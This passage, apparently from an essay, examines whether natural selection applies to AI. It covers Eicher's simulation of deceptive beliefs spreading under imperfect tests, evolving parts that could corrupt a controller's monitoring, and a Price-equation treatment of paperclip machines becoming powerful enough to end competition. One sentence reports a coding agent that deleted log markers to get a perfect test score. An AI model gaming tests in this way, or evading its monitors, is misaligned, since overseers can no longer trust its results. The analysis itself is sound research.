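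Eicher ran each version at least 50 times. In the simplest version, with ρ at 0, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of the population at the start to 35% at the end. With ρ at 1, none remained. The quality of the test affected the final result much more than how strongly the test affected reproduction, which made little difference.

By giving selection more variants to choose from, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96 under strong selection. But with mutation, stronger selection also lowered the average true value slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083, leaving models that did very well on the test but were slightly harmful on average.

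When Eicher added questions to the test about common deceptive beliefs and made no other change, the models' true value fell. Gradually making the test a better guide to true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also reduced test scores. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, cutting the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raising true value without significantly changing test scores.

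Eicher's simulation weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception. The simulated models are domesticated, because only their performance on the test determines which of them reproduce. They have no plans and can't pretend to be anything, yet harmful beliefs that score well on the test can still spread. The result doesn't show how common this would be among real AI systems, because Eicher chose the distribution of beliefs and assumed that the test could improve. The models also have no fixed goals to defend, so the simulation is evidence about selection by developers rather than rivalry between agents.

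### Evolution inside a single machine

Selection might also act on the parts of a single AI. Berglas gives the example of an AI that adopts a better program for proving theorems, so the old one falls out of use and, in effect, dies. AI systems could also exchange parts until it was unclear how many separate systems there were. Bacteria similarly exchange plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can spread even when this doesn't benefit the bacterium that passes them on.

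A commenter who agreed that parts could be exchanged pointed out that an AI might decide for itself whether to adopt a new theorem prover. Like a breeder, it could then select the parts that best served its goal. This protects the goal only if the AI can tell which parts serve it. The coding agent that deleted the markers in its log got a perfect score because its changes defeated the test.

*Deconfusing AI and evolution* makes a more ambitious argument about machinery that maintains itself without people. It can be set out in four steps:

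1. The machinery consists of many physical parts and pieces of code, which vary and need constant replacement.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that make the machinery more likely to keep or reproduce them.
3. The central controller can detect and correct only some of these effects, because the machinery interacts with the world in far more ways than the controller can model.
4. Selection will therefore favor some variants for effects that the controller can't correct, whatever goal it has.

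Error-correcting codes can keep a program's bits unchanged, but the same program can have different effects as its surroundings change, so these codes alone are not enough to rebut this argument.

A better objection is that selection needs inheritance. A pump may happen to wear in a way that makes it last longer, but if the machine builds every new pump from the original blueprint, the next pump won't have that advantage. The argument applies only to variations that pass to later parts, such as useful new code or a fault that a tool copies into the tools it makes.

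Another objection is that a controller doesn't have to track everything to protect its goal. The paperclip machine can count its clips. If evolving parts start to reduce the number, it can investigate and replace them without knowing how the problem started. A bigger danger is that those parts could also corrupt the count.

Changes that don't affect the number of clips may still matter a great deal to people. For example, the machinery might gradually favor parts that work best in hot, dry, poisonous air. A controller meant to keep people safe has to monitor much more than clips, which makes the argument harder to answer. But even if a controller can't correct every effect, the uncorrected ones won't necessarily defeat its goal in the end. That depends on whether they build up faster than the controller can find and reverse them.

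### Fixed goals in a changing population

Hendrycks uses the Price equation, a general description of evolution that doesn't mention genes, to justify applying natural selection to AI. The equation also separates two ways in which the mix of goals in a population can change:

Change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Let *z* be 1 for a machine whose goal is paperclips and 0 for a machine whose only goal is growth. The average of *z* is the share of the population whose goal is paperclips. Each machine has a growth factor *w*, and the average is w̄. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is negative if the paperclip machines grow more slowly. Δ*z* is the change in *z* from a machine to its successor, and E is an average over all the machines.

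The covariance term measures selection between agents. The other term measures changes within each agent's lineage, including mutations and value drift. If every agent keeps its goal, Δ*z* is always zero, so the second term disappears and only the covariance term remains.

Suppose we measure the population by resources instead of by number of machines, and each kind of machine starts with half of all resources. If paperclip machines grow by 9% and the others by 10%, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.09 − 1.10) = −0.0025. Dividing by the average growth factor, 1.095, shows that the paperclip machines' share of resources falls by about 0.23 percentage points in the first period. The table compares this with a population in which both kinds grow equally fast, but one in a thousand paperclip machines loses its goal each period.

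| Population | Share wanting paperclips after 100 periods | After 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals, equal growth | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed goals, paperclip machines grow by 9% instead of 10% | 29% | 1% |
| Some machines lose their goal, equal growth | 45% | 30% |

In the population with unequal growth, no machine ever changes its goal, but after 500 periods, machines with a different goal from the paperclip machines control 99% of the resources.

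The paperclip machines could prevent this by postponing all clip-making, or by becoming powerful enough to end the competition. They could also follow Bostrom's suggestion and change which agents do well. Suppose they taxed every machine that makes no clips 1% of its resources each period, and destroyed the proceeds. Both kinds of machine would then grow by 9%, and the mix of goals would stop changing. The machines that want only to grow would have no reason to agree to this, so the paperclip machines would have to enforce it. They would have half of all resources at the start, but only 1% if they waited 500 periods.
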